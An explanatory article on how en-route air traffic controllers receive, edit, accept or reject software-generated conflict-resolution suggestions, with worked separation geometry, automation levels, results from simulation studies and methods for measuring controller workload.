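# How air traffic controllers accept, change and override automated suggestions, and how much detail they need

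## What a tactical controller does and what the automation suggests

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart on the way to their destinations. They do this by giving pilots instructions and permissions, called clearances, such as to turn to a heading, climb to a level or slow down. For more than fifty years, researchers have tried to write software that can work out clearances on its own. A suggestion is a clearance that the software proposes to a controller, who decides what to do with it. Many research papers call this an "advisory" or "resolution advisory". The controller may have a few minutes to issue, change or refuse it, but sometimes has only seconds.

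Most of this research is about en-route controllers, who manage flights between the busy airspace around one airport and the busy airspace around the next.

### A sector and its two controllers

Control centres divide their airspace into sectors and give each sector to a small team. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) document *Part 2. Air Route Traffic Control Centers* sets the usual crew at one radar controller and one radar associate. The radar controller talks to pilots by radio, watches the radar display and issues most of the clearances. The radar associate, whom many European centres would call the planning controller, works more on traffic that has yet to arrive. Associates talk to neighbouring sectors by telephone, keep the flight data in order and look ahead for problems.

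The two positions' duties overlap more than their titles suggest. The FAA's *Section 10. Team Position Responsibilities* lists "ensure separation" first for both positions and says there is no absolute division between them. The tasks are the same whether one, two or three people work the sector. A controller working alone has to divide their attention between a suggestion, the radio, the telephone and every other aircraft on the screen.

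Before a flight crosses a sector boundary, the teams on either side also agree where it will cross and at what level, and then the first team hands it over. Controllers call this coordination, and students at the training college of NATS, Britain's main air traffic control provider, are graded on it. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports how two experimental programs performed in simulated exercises from that college, with its instructors as examiners. Hawk, a rule-based program, failed coordination at its first attempt. Three of its aircraft missed their agreed exit levels, one of them badly enough to involve two other sectors above. A clearance that fixes a problem in one sector can create work in the next, so a controller who receives a suggestion has to consider neighbouring sectors as well as the two aircraft in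 it.

### How far apart is far enough

In the main US en-route system, the FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation* requires 5 nautical miles between aircraft below flight level 600, which is roughly 60,000 feet. (A flight level is an altitude in hundreds of feet, measured against a standard air pressure.) The minimum is 10 nautical miles at or above that level, and 3 nautical miles in specially defined areas with good radar or satellite-based tracking, up to flight level 230. The FAA's *Section 8. Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum (RVSM)* allows 1,000 feet of vertical separation between suitably equipped aircraft from flight level 290 to 410, where most airliners cruise. Aircraft need only horizontal or vertical separation, so a jet may pass directly over another with 1,000 feet between them.

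Unless they have coordinated, controllers of adjacent sectors each keep their aircraft at least 2.5 miles from the shared boundary. This is half the 5-mile minimum separation, so aircraft on opposite sides of the boundary stay at least 5 miles apart.

A conflict is a *predicted* breach of these minima, and predictions become less accurate further into the future. Wind differs from the forecast, pilots respond at different speeds, and a heavy aircraft climbs more slowly than the software predicted. The software can allow for this by requiring more separation the further ahead the prediction is. ARGOS, a prototype under development at EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre, requires 5 miles now, 6 miles one minute ahead and 8 miles eight minutes ahead (Hendrickx, *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*).

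In their first months of training, controllers learn a stricter standard than "no conflict predicted". NATS teaches students to issue clearances that will keep aircraft apart even if the controller never gives another instruction. Instructors call this ensuring separation, as opposed to merely having it. Neither of the programs that Carvell and colleagues tested ever let two aircraft get too close, yet the assessor graded both unsatisfactory on safety. By the assessor's count, Hawk issued one unsafe clearance and failed to ensure separation six times. After its developers revised it, Hawk passed in planning, coordination and general controlling technique but still failed on safety. These results date from 2025 and cover only one rule-based and one optimising program, so later software may do better.

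### Hours, minutes and seconds

Flow planning happens hours, and sometimes days, before any of this. Traffic managers compare the expected number of flights with the capacity of airports and sectors, and spread flights out where there are too many. According to the FAA, the usual measures are rerouting flights, delaying or stopping departures on the ground, and setting "miles-in-trail", a fixed distance between successive aircraft on the same route. These measures determine how many aircraft a sector will receive, but not which of two converging aircraft should turn.

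That choice belongs to tactical control, which begins when an aircraft is in the sector or about to enter it and deals with the minutes ahead. Controllers often have a conflict probe, software that predicts flight paths and flags conflicts without proposing a solution. The American probe predicts conflicts up to about 20 minutes ahead. Controllers usually don't act on the earliest predictions, because many of those conflicts disappear by themselves.

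Suggestions are useful in the minutes before a short-term conflict alert, when a problem is fairly certain and several good solutions are still available. The alert appears on the controller's screen in about the last two minutes before a predicted conflict, and collision-avoidance alerts follow in the cockpit. By then nobody has time to compare options.

### A crossing encounter

For example, two jets might be flying at the same level, each at 480 knots, or 8 miles a minute. Aircraft A is heading east and aircraft B north, and each is 40 miles from the point where their paths cross. They are 56.6 miles apart (40 × √2), and if nobody acts they will meet in five minutes.

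Suppose the controller turns B to the left by an angle *t*, so that it passes behind A. An observer on board A, before the turn, would see B coming straight in along a fixed line. The direction of that line depends on the difference between the two velocities. When the speeds are equal, the difference always lies at right angles to the line that bisects the two headings. If one heading turns by *t*, the bisector turns by half of *t*, and so does the line of approach. B now misses A by

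closest approach = 56.6 × sin(*t*/2) miles.

A 10-degree turn gives 4.93 miles, just under the 5-mile minimum, and a 15-degree turn gives 7.4 miles. The smallest turn that reaches 5 miles is 10.1 degrees, but controllers normally assign headings in steps of 5 degrees, so in practice they would assign a 15-degree turn.

The formula assumes that B turns instantly, that there is no wind and that both aircraft hold their speed. Real turns begin late because the controller has to give the instruction, the pilot has to read it back and the aircraft has to bank. For every 15 seconds of delay, each aircraft flies 2 miles closer to the crossing.

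Waiting is expensive in the same way. The same geometry gives these figures for a turn that begins later:

| Minutes before B turns | Distance apart at the turn | Smallest turn that keeps 5 miles | Closest approach after a 15-degree turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.6 miles | 10.1° | 7.4 miles |
| 1 | 45.3 miles | 12.7° | 5.9 miles |
| 2 | 33.9 miles | 16.9° | 4.4 miles |
| 3 | 22.6 miles | 25.5° | 3.0 miles |
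| 4 | 11.3 miles | 52.5° | 1.5 miles |

A suggestion to turn B by 15 degrees is sound when it first appears. Two minutes later it leads to a breach, unless the software has kept recalculating. (The bottom row is only arithmetic: no airliner turns 52 degrees in an instant.)

An 11-degree turn would give 5.4 miles of separation, which meets the legal minimum but leaves almost no margin for wind or a slow pilot. The closest approach would come about four and a half minutes later. If the spacing required by the Maastricht rule increases evenly between the points that Hendrickx gives, it would be about 7 miles that far ahead. Of the two turns, only the 15-degree one would meet that requirement.

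The controller has many other options, such as turning A or moving either aircraft up or down by 1,000 feet if the next level is free. B could also turn right by 15 degrees and pass in front of A, and the formula gives the same 7.4 miles. Software that ranked solutions by closest approach alone would rank the two turns equally, but a controller might well prefer one.

### From finding the conflict to sending the clearance

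Handling a conflict takes four steps: detecting it, listing possible solutions, choosing one, and sending it to the aircraft. Software can do any of these steps and leave the rest to the controller.

Engineers usually describe the division with a ten-point scale that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. They were thinking about remote-controlled submarines, but the scale carries over easily. Applied to the crossing encounter, its first seven levels look like this:

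| Level | What the software does | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help with the decision | Finds a solution and issues it |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Picks one and issues it |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | Picks one and issues it |
| 4 | Suggests "turn B left 15 degrees" | Issues, changes or rejects it |
| 5 | Sends that turn if the controller approves | Approves or refuses |
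| 6 | Sends that turn after a short wait | Stops it in time, or lets it go |
| 7 | Sends that turn and then reports it | Watches, and steps in afterwards if necessary |

From level 8 to level 10, the controller learns less and less about what the software has done, and at level 10 the software acts without regard to the controller.

Level 5 is control by consent, where nothing reaches an aircraft until the controller approves it. Level 6 is control by exception, where the automation acts unless the controller stops it. The two can look almost identical on a screen, with the same suggestion and buttons. But if the controller is too busy to respond to a suggested turn, B keeps flying towards A under consent and turns under exception, even if the turn is a bad idea.

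Levels 4 and 5 differ mainly in how the clearance reaches the cockpit. At level 4 the controller reads the suggestion and then speaks it over the radio. At level 5 the controller approves it with a click, and the software sends it by data link as a text message. The decision is the same, but a click is quicker than a radio call and perhaps easier to make without thinking.

A single number doesn't show which parts of the task are automated, however. A conflict probe predicts and compares every flight path in the sector, but it scores 1 in the table because it gives no help with the decision. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the task into four functions, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and executing it. A conflict probe is then high on analysis and low on selection,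 because the controller still has to decide what to do. A system that proposes a turn but leaves the controller to read it out is high on analysis, in the middle on selection and low on execution.

### What is in service in late 2026

The newest AI tool in American air traffic control, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), works on traffic flows. The FAA began using it around Washington, D.C., on September 21, 2026. *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) describes a system that combines about 200 streams of data, such as weather, traffic and staffing, to predict congestion hours or days ahead. On November 10, the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to all 22 of its en-route centres.

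The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes the system as a "planning layer" and leaves controllers responsible for separation. The US Department of Transportation's *Modern Skies* (2026) presents it as a way to coordinate schedules and routes before aircraft depart. The "conflicts" in these documents are largely clashes between schedules, weather and capacity, not two jets five minutes from a crossing. Press coverage has sometimes made the system sound like a tactical tool. The Star's *FAA taps Air Space Intelligence for AI traffic control tool* (2026) gave the example of software that predicts when two flights might converge and offers controllers a change of route.

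A SMART recommendation passes through too many people to deal with the crossing encounter. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that specialists in Washington study the output and forward recommendations to the national command centre in Virginia. The command centre passes them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to act. In its first seven weeks SMART helped to reroute 180 flights, by the FAA's count, or fewer than four a day, with an average saving of 10 minutes each. In October, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend the tool until it answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. The November announcement did not address those questions. The controllers' union and the FAA do agree on the division of labour. Nick Daniels, the union's president, said in April, "Humans will separate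 airplanes" (quoted in AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September*).

Carvell and colleagues, whose work is part of the British research partnership Project Bluebird, wrote in January 2026 that the tactical control tools in operation around the world identify possible conflicts and predict flight paths but do not suggest what to do. That is slightly too broad, since arrival managers, which put flights in order for landing, have long shown controllers how much time each flight should lose or gain. For conflicts between aircraft, though, EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* describes the same limit in current aids. The nearest exception Carvell and colleagues could find was ARGOS itself, which is meant to propose solutions and in some conditions carry them out, but it was not yet in operation.

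No centre appears to have put conflict-solving suggestions into daily service since then, though one could have done so with little publicity. Nearly everything researchers know about how controllers treat suggestions therefore comes from simulations and trials, where the traffic is artificial and a bad decision endangers no passengers.

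## Accepting, changing or rejecting a suggestion, step by step

Suppose the conflict probe flags aircraft A and B five minutes before their paths cross, and the software suggests turning B left by 15 degrees. The controller has to notice the suggestion, judge it and issue it to the pilot, who then has to reply and act. The aircraft keep moving while each of these steps takes place.

### How a suggestion reaches the screen

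Problems can arise before the controller has a suggestion to read. A conflict probe may find a conflict late, for instance because an aircraft starts to climb earlier than predicted. It may also flag a conflict that would have resolved itself, so that the controller moves an aircraft unnecessarily. *Analysis of Interactive Conflict Resolution Tool Usage in a Mixed Equipage Environment* (Homola, Morey and colleagues) reports both problems from a NASA simulation in August 2012. Most conflicts in the simulation appeared nine or ten minutes ahead, but a few appeared with less than three minutes left.

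When the software has found a solution, it can show it immediately or wait until the controller asks. The European research project AWARE built a tool that shows the solution immediately, in a coloured pop-up window beside the labels of the two aircraft. A left click accepts the manoeuvre and a right click cancels it (Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues, 2026, *Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration in AI-Enhanced Air Traffic Control*). NASA's 2012 software showed conflicts automatically but offered a solution only on request. A pop-up helps a controller who has missed the conflict, but it interrupts one who already has a plan. Waiting for a request avoids that interruption but doesn't help a controller who is too busy to ask.

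A controller who hasn't been watching the traffic before a conflict appears may also need longer to deal with it. *Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task*, by Mercer, Gomez and colleagues, reports a May 2015 simulation in which eight retired FAA controllers each worked one sector alone. In one condition, the screen hid all traffic until the software detected a conflict. In the other, the controllers watched the traffic and found the conflicts themselves. They issued a clearance within 30 seconds of detection in 49% of cases when the software detected the conflict, and in 59% when they detected it themselves. With 20% more traffic, the gap widened to 51% versus 64%.

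The method may explain part of that gap. Controllers noted more clutter on the screen when the software detected conflicts, and they may have had to untangle overlapping aircraft labels before dealing with the conflict. In the other condition, timing started only when the controller pressed a key to report a conflict, and some probably pressed it late. Neither condition included suggestions. Still, the result counts against the idea that software saves controllers time just by finding the conflict.

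Designers must also choose between offering one suggestion and several. AWARE's tool ranks its solutions by fixed rules and shows only the best one in the pop-up. When nine controllers from various air traffic control providers discussed it in Malmö in November 2025, many wanted several alternatives so they could pick one that suited local practice and their own style. Some said they would take a single suggestion under heavy workload if they trusted the system and could apply the suggestion quickly. EUROCONTROL wants ARGOS, the Maastricht prototype, to show the set of conflict-free solutions and propose the best ones. Comparing a longer list takes more time, though, which leaves controllers less time to apply a solution while it still works.

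### What delay costs, and when a suggestion expires

In the crossing encounter, the smallest turn that keeps A and B 5 miles apart grows from about 10 degrees now to 26 after three minutes, because it depends on how far apart they are when B turns:

smallest turn = 2 × arcsin(5 ÷ distance apart when B turns).

Solved for time, the formula gives every turn an expiry time:

| Turn for B | Latest moment B can start turning and still miss A by 5 miles |
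|---|---|
| 11° | 23 seconds after the suggestion appears |
| 15° | 1 minute 36 seconds |
| 20° | 2 minutes 27 seconds |
| 25° | 2 minutes 57 seconds |
| 30° | 3 minutes 17 seconds |

Going from 15 to 20 degrees gains 51 seconds, but going from 25 to 30 gains only 20. The controllers in Malmö described a similar trade-off between time and the size of the change. They said they prefer small changes of speed or heading when they have plenty of time, and use larger turns or change an aircraft's level when time is short.

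Each AWARE suggestion expires after 30 seconds, and the software recalculates from fresh data if the conflict is still there. It calculates the new flight path three times, as if the aircraft acted at once, 15 seconds late and 30 seconds late, and treats the solution as conflict-free only if all three paths are clear. AWARE doesn't propose heading turns like the one for B, but the same test works for them. An 11-degree turn would fail, because it would leave 5.4 miles between the aircraft if made at once and 5.2 miles if made 15 seconds late, but only 4.9 miles if made 30 seconds late. A 15-degree turn would pass, because it would still leave 6.6 miles if made 30 seconds late.

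Thirty seconds may be too short. In the experiment by Mercer and colleagues, controllers took longer than that to issue about half of the clearances for conflicts the software had found. However, they had to think of a solution themselves, and judging a ready-made one could be quicker. The pilot's response also adds delay, so if the controller clicks after 29 seconds and the pilot needs another 20, the aircraft turns after a longer delay than any of the three that the software tested. Withdrawing the suggestion early enough to leave time for the pilot would be safer.

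A suggestion that expires while the controller is reading it wastes their time. Worse, if a new suggestion replaces it in the same window, the controller may click on one they haven't read, which might turn the other aircraft instead. Frequent recalculation can cause both problems, and Hendrickx lists "stable solutions" among the first requirements for ARGOS, alongside keeping the traffic free of conflicts.

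Another approach is to tie the clearance to the position of the aircraft instead of the clock. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach in Agent Mallard, an experimental program built on Project Bluebird's airspace simulator. Mallard can delay a turn until two aircraft are more than 5 miles apart sideways. If the wind slows one of them, the condition is still correct, but a turn scheduled for 10:42 might not be.

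### Five ways to respond

A controller who likes only part of a suggestion can change it. To record this, Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, used a graded scale in the European research project MAHALO. Applied to "turn B left 15 degrees", it looks like this:

| Response | What the controller keeps | Example |
|---|---|---|
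| Accept | Everything | Turn B left 15 degrees |
| Nudge | The aircraft and the direction of turn | Turn B left 20 degrees |
| Adjust | The aircraft and the use of a turn | Turn B right 15 degrees |
| Change | Only the aircraft | Climb B by 1,000 feet |
| Reject | Nothing | Turn A instead |

In the project's first round of simulations, in Italy, controllers had only the first four responses and couldn't give instructions to the other aircraft in the conflict. The second round, in Sweden, added a "reject" button that released the other aircraft. Acceptance rates from the Italian round therefore don't reflect outright refusals, which the simulator didn't allow.

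The scale also shows that two studies could report very different acceptance rates for identical behaviour, depending on which responses the researchers count as rejections. If a controller in MAHALO turned B right instead of left, Westin and colleagues recorded an adjustment, one of the milder responses on their scale. In NASA's 2012 simulation, Homola and colleagues counted a turn in the opposite direction to the one suggested as a rejection.

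### Checking a change, and trying again after a refusal

Even a small edit can make a checked solution unsafe. If the controller increases B's turn from 15 to 20 degrees, its closest approach to A grows from 7.4 to 9.8 miles, but B is now on a path that the software may not have checked against the other aircraft in the sector.

In one of AWARE's test cases, two jets were two minutes from passing 1.5 miles apart. One was cruising at flight level 370 and the other was descending to that level. The tool tried nine manoeuvres in one or two seconds and ruled out seven, six of them because of a third aircraft at flight level 380. The two that worked were shortcuts to a later point on the cruising jet's route, and both required the controller to coordinate with the next sector with two minutes left. A controller who edited one of them by eye could easily have missed the third aircraft.

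Software can check an edit before or after the controller issues it. In NASA's 2012 tools, the conflict probe tested altitudes before the controller chose one, and a menu showed each level either as clear or with the time until separation would be lost. AWARE's prototype recalculates after the controller has carried out a manoeuvre, when the pilot may already be acting on it. The controllers in Malmö consistently asked for a "what-if" function to try out a clearance first.

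Mallard checks its changes more thoroughly than the other programs do. Whenever it alters one aircraft's plan, it simulates the entire sector again, up to an hour ahead, with different winds and with pilots who respond slowly. It also simulates 15 minutes in which radio contact fails and every aircraft continues on its last clearance. If the change creates a new conflict, the program tries to solve it or goes back and takes the next strategy on its list. It repeats this cycle every few seconds. So far Kent and colleagues have tried it only in simplified scenarios, on fixed parallel routes that leave it far fewer choices than a controller has in open airspace.

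After a refusal, the software needs to offer something different or leave the controller alone. AWARE's tool ranks solutions by safety, efficiency, size of level change, distance from the conflict and effect on the route. None of these criteria accounts for an earlier refusal, so if the traffic hasn't changed much, the same suggestion could return 30 seconds later. Mallard's search could in principle treat a refusal as a failed strategy and try the next one on its list. NASA's resolver left the next step to the controller, who could ask again and indicate a different preference.

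If a controller rejects a suggestion without giving a reason, the software has little information for choosing the next one. A controller who rejects "turn B left" might object to the direction, to turning B at all or to acting so early, and each objection requires a different second suggestion. Asking for the reason would help the software choose, but it would take up more of the controller's time.

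Sometimes there is no second suggestion. When AWARE's tool finds no valid manoeuvre, it displays an alert with the details of the conflict, and the controller has to find a solution alone. This is most likely in crowded airspace, where the controller also has the least time to find one.

### What happens if the controller does nothing

Under control by consent, A and B keep converging, and after 1 minute 36 seconds the 15-degree turn is no longer enough. By the time the short-term conflict alert comes on, B needs a turn of about 26 degrees.

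Under control by exception with a 30-second timer, the software sends the turn by itself. If the pilot takes another 22 seconds to begin, A and B pass 6.1 miles apart. This protects both aircraft when the controller is on the telephone or looking at another part of the sector. But the software can't distinguish silent agreement from inattention, so it would also send a bad turn.

A label such as "execution mode" doesn't settle whether the software needs the controller's approval to act. Pérez-Castán and colleagues first write that in AWARE's execution mode the software carries out a manoeuvre after informing the controller for a set period, initially 30 seconds, which is control by exception. They then write that the controller must accept or reject the manoeuvre and that the software executes it if the controller accepts, which is control by consent. They note that these modes need further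 definition. A controller would have to know which form of control applies before using the tool, because ignoring a doubtful suggestion is safe only under control by consent.

The nine controllers overwhelmingly preferred a tool that assists them but leaves them the decision. They saw automatic execution more as a safety net just before the short-term conflict alert, for moments when they had no time or had lost track of the situation. The software would therefore need their consent early in a conflict and could act without it only late. This limits how often the software acts alone, but in the crossing encounter, aircraft B would by then need a turn of about 25 degrees instead of 10. EUROCONTROL's plan for ARGOS depends more on the conditions. For example, it would let the software carry out its own solutions in night traffic.

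AWARE's tool stops proposing climbs and descents of 1,000 or 2,000 feet when less than a minute remains before a collision. This is because onboard collision-avoidance systems can order pilots to climb or descend about 35 seconds beforehand, and a controller's instruction to change level could contradict that order.

### From the controller's decision to the turn

Once the controller has decided, the clearance goes out by voice or data link. The pilot reads a spoken clearance back so the controller can catch mistakes. Data link takes only a click, but controllers can't rely on it when time is short. In *Section 2. En Route Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)*, the FAA tells them not to use it for immediate or expeditious clearances unless voice isn't feasible. The aviation news outlet AIN (2026) reports that EUROCONTROL's guidance also allows for voice in some time-critical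 situations, and when the network is slow or loses messages. Data link therefore saves work mainly on early suggestions, because a late one will usually need a radio call.

Pilots answer a data link clearance with WILCO ("will comply"), UNABLE or STANDBY. WILCO and UNABLE close the exchange, but after STANDBY the message stays open and the controller doesn't know whether B will turn. To replace an open clearance, the controller must use voice and, if the original message had several parts, restate all of it. The controller may cancel the old message only after the pilot has acknowledged the new clearance by voice. These rules prevent a pilot from acting on an instruction that the controller believes is no longer in effect, but they also make it slow to change a decision that took one click.

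A pilot can accept a message and still misread it. According to AIN, EUROCONTROL warns in its guidance that "cleared to" a waypoint via several others is a change of route, while "proceed direct to" means flying straight to one point. A pilot who confuses them will fly a path that the software never checked. To avoid errors, EUROCONTROL urges crews to use the function that loads the message into the aircraft's systems.

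Nobody yet has good figures for how long pilots take to act. Krauth, Gaume and colleagues (2026), in *Reviews and Responses for A Methodology for Quantifying Response Times*, separate the controller's delay, from noticing a conflict to giving an instruction, from the pilot's delay, from receiving it to starting the manoeuvre. They match radio recordings from Maastricht's airspace with aircraft tracks. In one case the pilot took 22 seconds, during which A and B would come 4 miles closer. Usable cases are still rare and need checking by hand, so the method has not yet produced a distribution of response times. Software that sets expiry times needs that distribution, especially the slowest few per cent of responses, because an average would leave too little time for a slow crew. Wüstenbecker, Renkhoff and colleagues, in *Analysis and Prediction of Pilot Response Time to Air Traffic Control Clearances*,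 also describe large-scale research on real operations as limited.

The controller then has to check that B really turns. Radar shows a wrong turn only after it has begun, but data from the aircraft can reveal some errors sooner. Hendrickx describes a check for clearances that Maastricht sends by data link. The ground system compares a new level with the one the crew has selected, and a new route with the path that the aircraft's computer predicts. If a heading or level is temporary, the controller must also remember to send the aircraft back to its original route or level. AWARE's tool shows whether each solution will need this second clearance, and gives priority to solutions that don't.

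### How controllers used NASA's resolver in 2012

An August 2012 simulation at NASA's Ames Research Center produced one of the more detailed records of what controllers do when they are free to accept or reject the software's solutions. It compared four stages of automation, from current practice to almost full automation. Homola and colleagues analysed the third stage, in which controllers remained responsible for separation and could ask an "auto resolver" for a solution. Traffic was about 50% heavier than in real operations at the time, and half of the aircraft had data link.

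Six current front-line managers from American en-route centres and one recently retired manager took part. Five of the seven worked as radar controllers, each in one of five adjacent high-altitude sectors modelled on airspace around Cleveland. The other two acted as supervisors and decided when a controller needed help from a radar associate. Retired controllers filled the associate positions and handled the surrounding airspace, and 20 pilots flew the simulated aircraft. Each of the six runs lasted 40 minutes, with traffic peaking near the middle.

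Controllers could request a solution in four ways, and each gave the software a different preference:

| Where the controller clicked | What the software tried to do |
|---|---|
| The altitude in an aircraft's label | Move that aircraft, looking first for a clear level |
| The route-planning symbol in the label | Move that aircraft sideways |
| The time to loss of separation in the label | Move that aircraft, either sideways or vertically |
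| The pair's row in the conflict list | Move either aircraft in any way |

The software could depart from these preferences if it found no other solution. Controllers clicked on the time far more often than on anything else. It seems they usually cared which aircraft moved and were happy to let the software choose how to move it. They used the conflict list for only 12% of requests.

Over the six runs, the system detected 727 different conflicts. Some appeared on more than one controller's screen, so there were 1,073 conflict displays in all. Controllers used the resolver in 22% of these, most often eight to nine minutes before the predicted loss of separation. They used it in 29% of conflicts where both aircraft had data link and in 19% of the others. Use varied more between sectors, from 6% to 34%, and the two sectors with the most conflicts had the lowest rates. Only one controller worked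 each sector, so the effect of the traffic can't be separated from that of the controller.

The controllers made 354 requests. The software found no solution for 72 of them, or one in five. After Homola and colleagues removed accidental clicks, repeated requests and a few other cases, 258 displayed solutions remained. The controllers implemented 118 (46%) and rejected 140 (54%). The 118 implemented solutions correspond to 11% of all the conflict displays, so controllers dealt with most conflicts in some other way, left them to a colleague or saw them disappear.

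The rejections followed a pattern:

| Type of solution | Rejected |
|---|---|
| Moves an aircraft without data link | 74% |
| Moves an aircraft with data link | 47% |
| Moves an aircraft under another controller | 75% |
| Moves an aircraft under the controller's own control | 51% |
| Loss of separation predicted outside the sector | 67% |
| Loss of separation predicted inside the sector | 45% |

Controllers more often refused solutions that would give them extra work. An aircraft without data link needed a radio call and a separate computer entry, and an aircraft under someone else's control needed coordination. If the conflict lay in another sector, the controller could leave it to a colleague. The comparison takes one factor at a time, even though an aircraft under another controller might also lack data link. With only five radar controllers, one person's habits could also shift the percentages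 considerably. The researchers inferred the motives from controllers' actions rather than asking for a reason at each refusal.

They reviewed screen recordings, radio recordings and flight paths for all 140 rejections to find out what the controller did next. Most often, the controller asked for a solution that moved the other aircraft. The second most common action was to give a different kind of clearance, typically a level change when the software had proposed a sideways one. The third was to leave the conflict alone until the aircraft passed to the next sector.

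The controllers refused more than half of the solutions, but rated their confidence in the resolver at an average of 5.5 out of 7. Two of the five ranked it as their favourite tool and the other three ranked it second. Their use of it stayed steady, at an average of 43 displayed solutions per run. Homola and colleagues suggest that controllers were sometimes "testing the waters", asking for a solution to see how it would affect the surrounding traffic and then issuing something else. The steady use is better evidence for this than the ratings, since people may rate a tool generously at the end of a trial. If the explanation is right, a rejected solution could still have helped the controller decide, and the 46% understates how useful the resolver was.

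The traffic was hard to handle, and aircraft lost separation 15 times in the six runs. The resolver was involved in two of these cases. In one, the conflict appeared less than a minute before separation was lost, though the software was designed for conflicts more than three minutes away. In the other, a departing aircraft climbed into the path of a jet passing overhead. A controller in the next sector asked the resolver for a solution three times, and it found none. Homola and colleagues conclude that using the resolver can't reasonably be blamed for either loss. In the second case, though, the controller responsible for the airspace where separation was lost never asked for a solution.

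## How workload is measured, and whether suggestions lower it

Controllers in NASA's 2012 trial tended to refuse suggestions that made extra work. It is harder to find out whether suggestions save work overall, because researchers have to separate task load from workload. Task load is the demand created by the traffic, such as the number of aircraft in the sector, how many are climbing and how many will come too close to each other. Workload is the effort a person needs to meet that demand. The crossing encounter puts the same task load on everyone, but a trainee may find it exhausting while an experienced controller may barely notice it.

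Researchers can count task load from the simulator's records, but they can only infer workload. Navia, Ibáñez-Gijón and colleagues (2025) point out in *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection* that workload can't be judged from a controller's results, because people work harder as the traffic gets harder. For example, two controllers may both keep every aircraft apart even though only one of them has time to spare.

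Workload also depends on what else the person has to do. Participants in *Analysis of human and automated separation assurance at varying traffic levels* (Homola, 2008) only had to resolve conflicts, and at the traffic levels of the time they rated their workload at about 1 on a scale from 1 to 7. In an earlier NASA simulation with similar traffic, participants also did many of a controller's other tasks, and their ratings averaged nearly 4.

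### Ratings during the run

The simplest method is to interrupt people and ask. In the Instantaneous Self-Assessment, a prompt appears every few minutes and the controller gives a number, usually from 1 (bored) to 5 (overloaded). The Air Traffic Workload Input Technique works the same way but has ten points. Hah, Willems and colleagues (2013), in *Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Advisories in the En Route Domain*, used a keypad version and reminded controllers before each run what the numbers meant:

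| Rating | What it means |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | The controller finishes everything easily and has time left |
| 3–5 | The controller finishes everything, but has less spare time and is more likely to make a mistake |
| 6–8 | The controller has no spare time and leaves some unessential tasks undone |
| 9–10 | The controller will probably leave essential tasks undone and concentrates on keeping aircraft apart |

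Ratings during a run show when workload rises, but people are least likely to answer when they are busiest. Hah and colleagues prompted controllers every two minutes and gave them 20 seconds to respond. They missed 14.8% of the prompts, and missed more late in the run, when traffic was heavy. An average of the remaining answers is probably too low because it leaves out some of the hardest moments.

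Studies may also use the same name for different questions. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (Borghini, Latrach and colleagues, 2026) describes an "instant self-assessment" that asked professional controllers every minute whether they were satisfied with how they were managing the traffic. A controller could be satisfied and still be close to overload.

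### Ratings after the run

The NASA Task Load Index is a questionnaire that people fill in after a run. They rate six aspects of the work, usually from 0 to 100, with higher numbers meaning more workload. For performance, 0 means perfect and 100 means failure.

In the full version, they also see every possible pair of the six aspects and choose the one that contributed more to their workload. There are 15 pairs. The number of times a person chooses an aspect becomes its weight, from 0 to 5, and the weights add up to 15. The score is

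workload = sum of (weight × rating) over the six scales ÷ 15.

For example, a controller might rate one run without suggestions and one with them:

| Scale | Weight | Rating without suggestions | Weight × rating | Rating with suggestions | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5 | 70 | 350 | 60 | 300 |
| Effort | 4 | 50 | 200 | 55 | 220 |
| Frustration | 3 | 20 | 60 | 30 | 90 |
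| Time pressure | 2 | 55 | 110 | 55 | 110 |
| Performance | 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Physical demand | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | | 750 | | 750 |

Both runs have a weighted score of 750 ÷ 15 = 50. The suggestions made the work less mentally demanding but more frustrating, and the total doesn't show either change. Many researchers skip the weights and use a plain average or sum, as Navia and colleagues did. The plain averages for these runs would be 39.2 and 40, so the same answers would show a slight increase in workload.

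A questionnaire given after a run doesn't interrupt the work, but it relies on memory. When Homola's participants handled double the normal traffic without suggestions, the highest workload rating they gave during a run averaged 3.7 out of 7. Afterwards, they rated their peak workload at 4.4. They may have remembered the run as harder than it was, or the peak may have fallen between prompts, which came only every five minutes.

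The Bedford scale, which comes from British flight testing, is quicker. The person answers up to three yes-or-no questions about whether they could complete the task, whether the workload was tolerable and whether it was satisfactory without reduction. The answers narrow a ten-point scale to a few numbers, and the person picks one based on how much spare capacity they had. Everyone follows the same steps, which makes the ratings easier to compare. But a single number can't show whether the work was difficult, rushed or annoying, and people may be poor judges of capacity they didn't use.

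### Comparing people with themselves

People use rating scales differently. Suppose controller P rates four runs 2, 2, 3 and 5 out of 10, and controller Q rates the same runs 5, 5, 6 and 8. Q may find the work harder or may just prefer higher numbers. If P worked mostly with suggestions and Q mostly without, comparing their averages would make the suggestions look very helpful.

To avoid this, researchers can have everyone work under every condition and convert each rating to a within-person score:

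score = (rating − that person's average) ÷ that person's standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how far the person's ratings typically lie from their own average. It is about 1.2 for both P and Q, so both get scores of −0.8, −0.8, 0 and 1.6. These scores keep the pattern across the runs but remove the difference in how P and Q use the rating scale.

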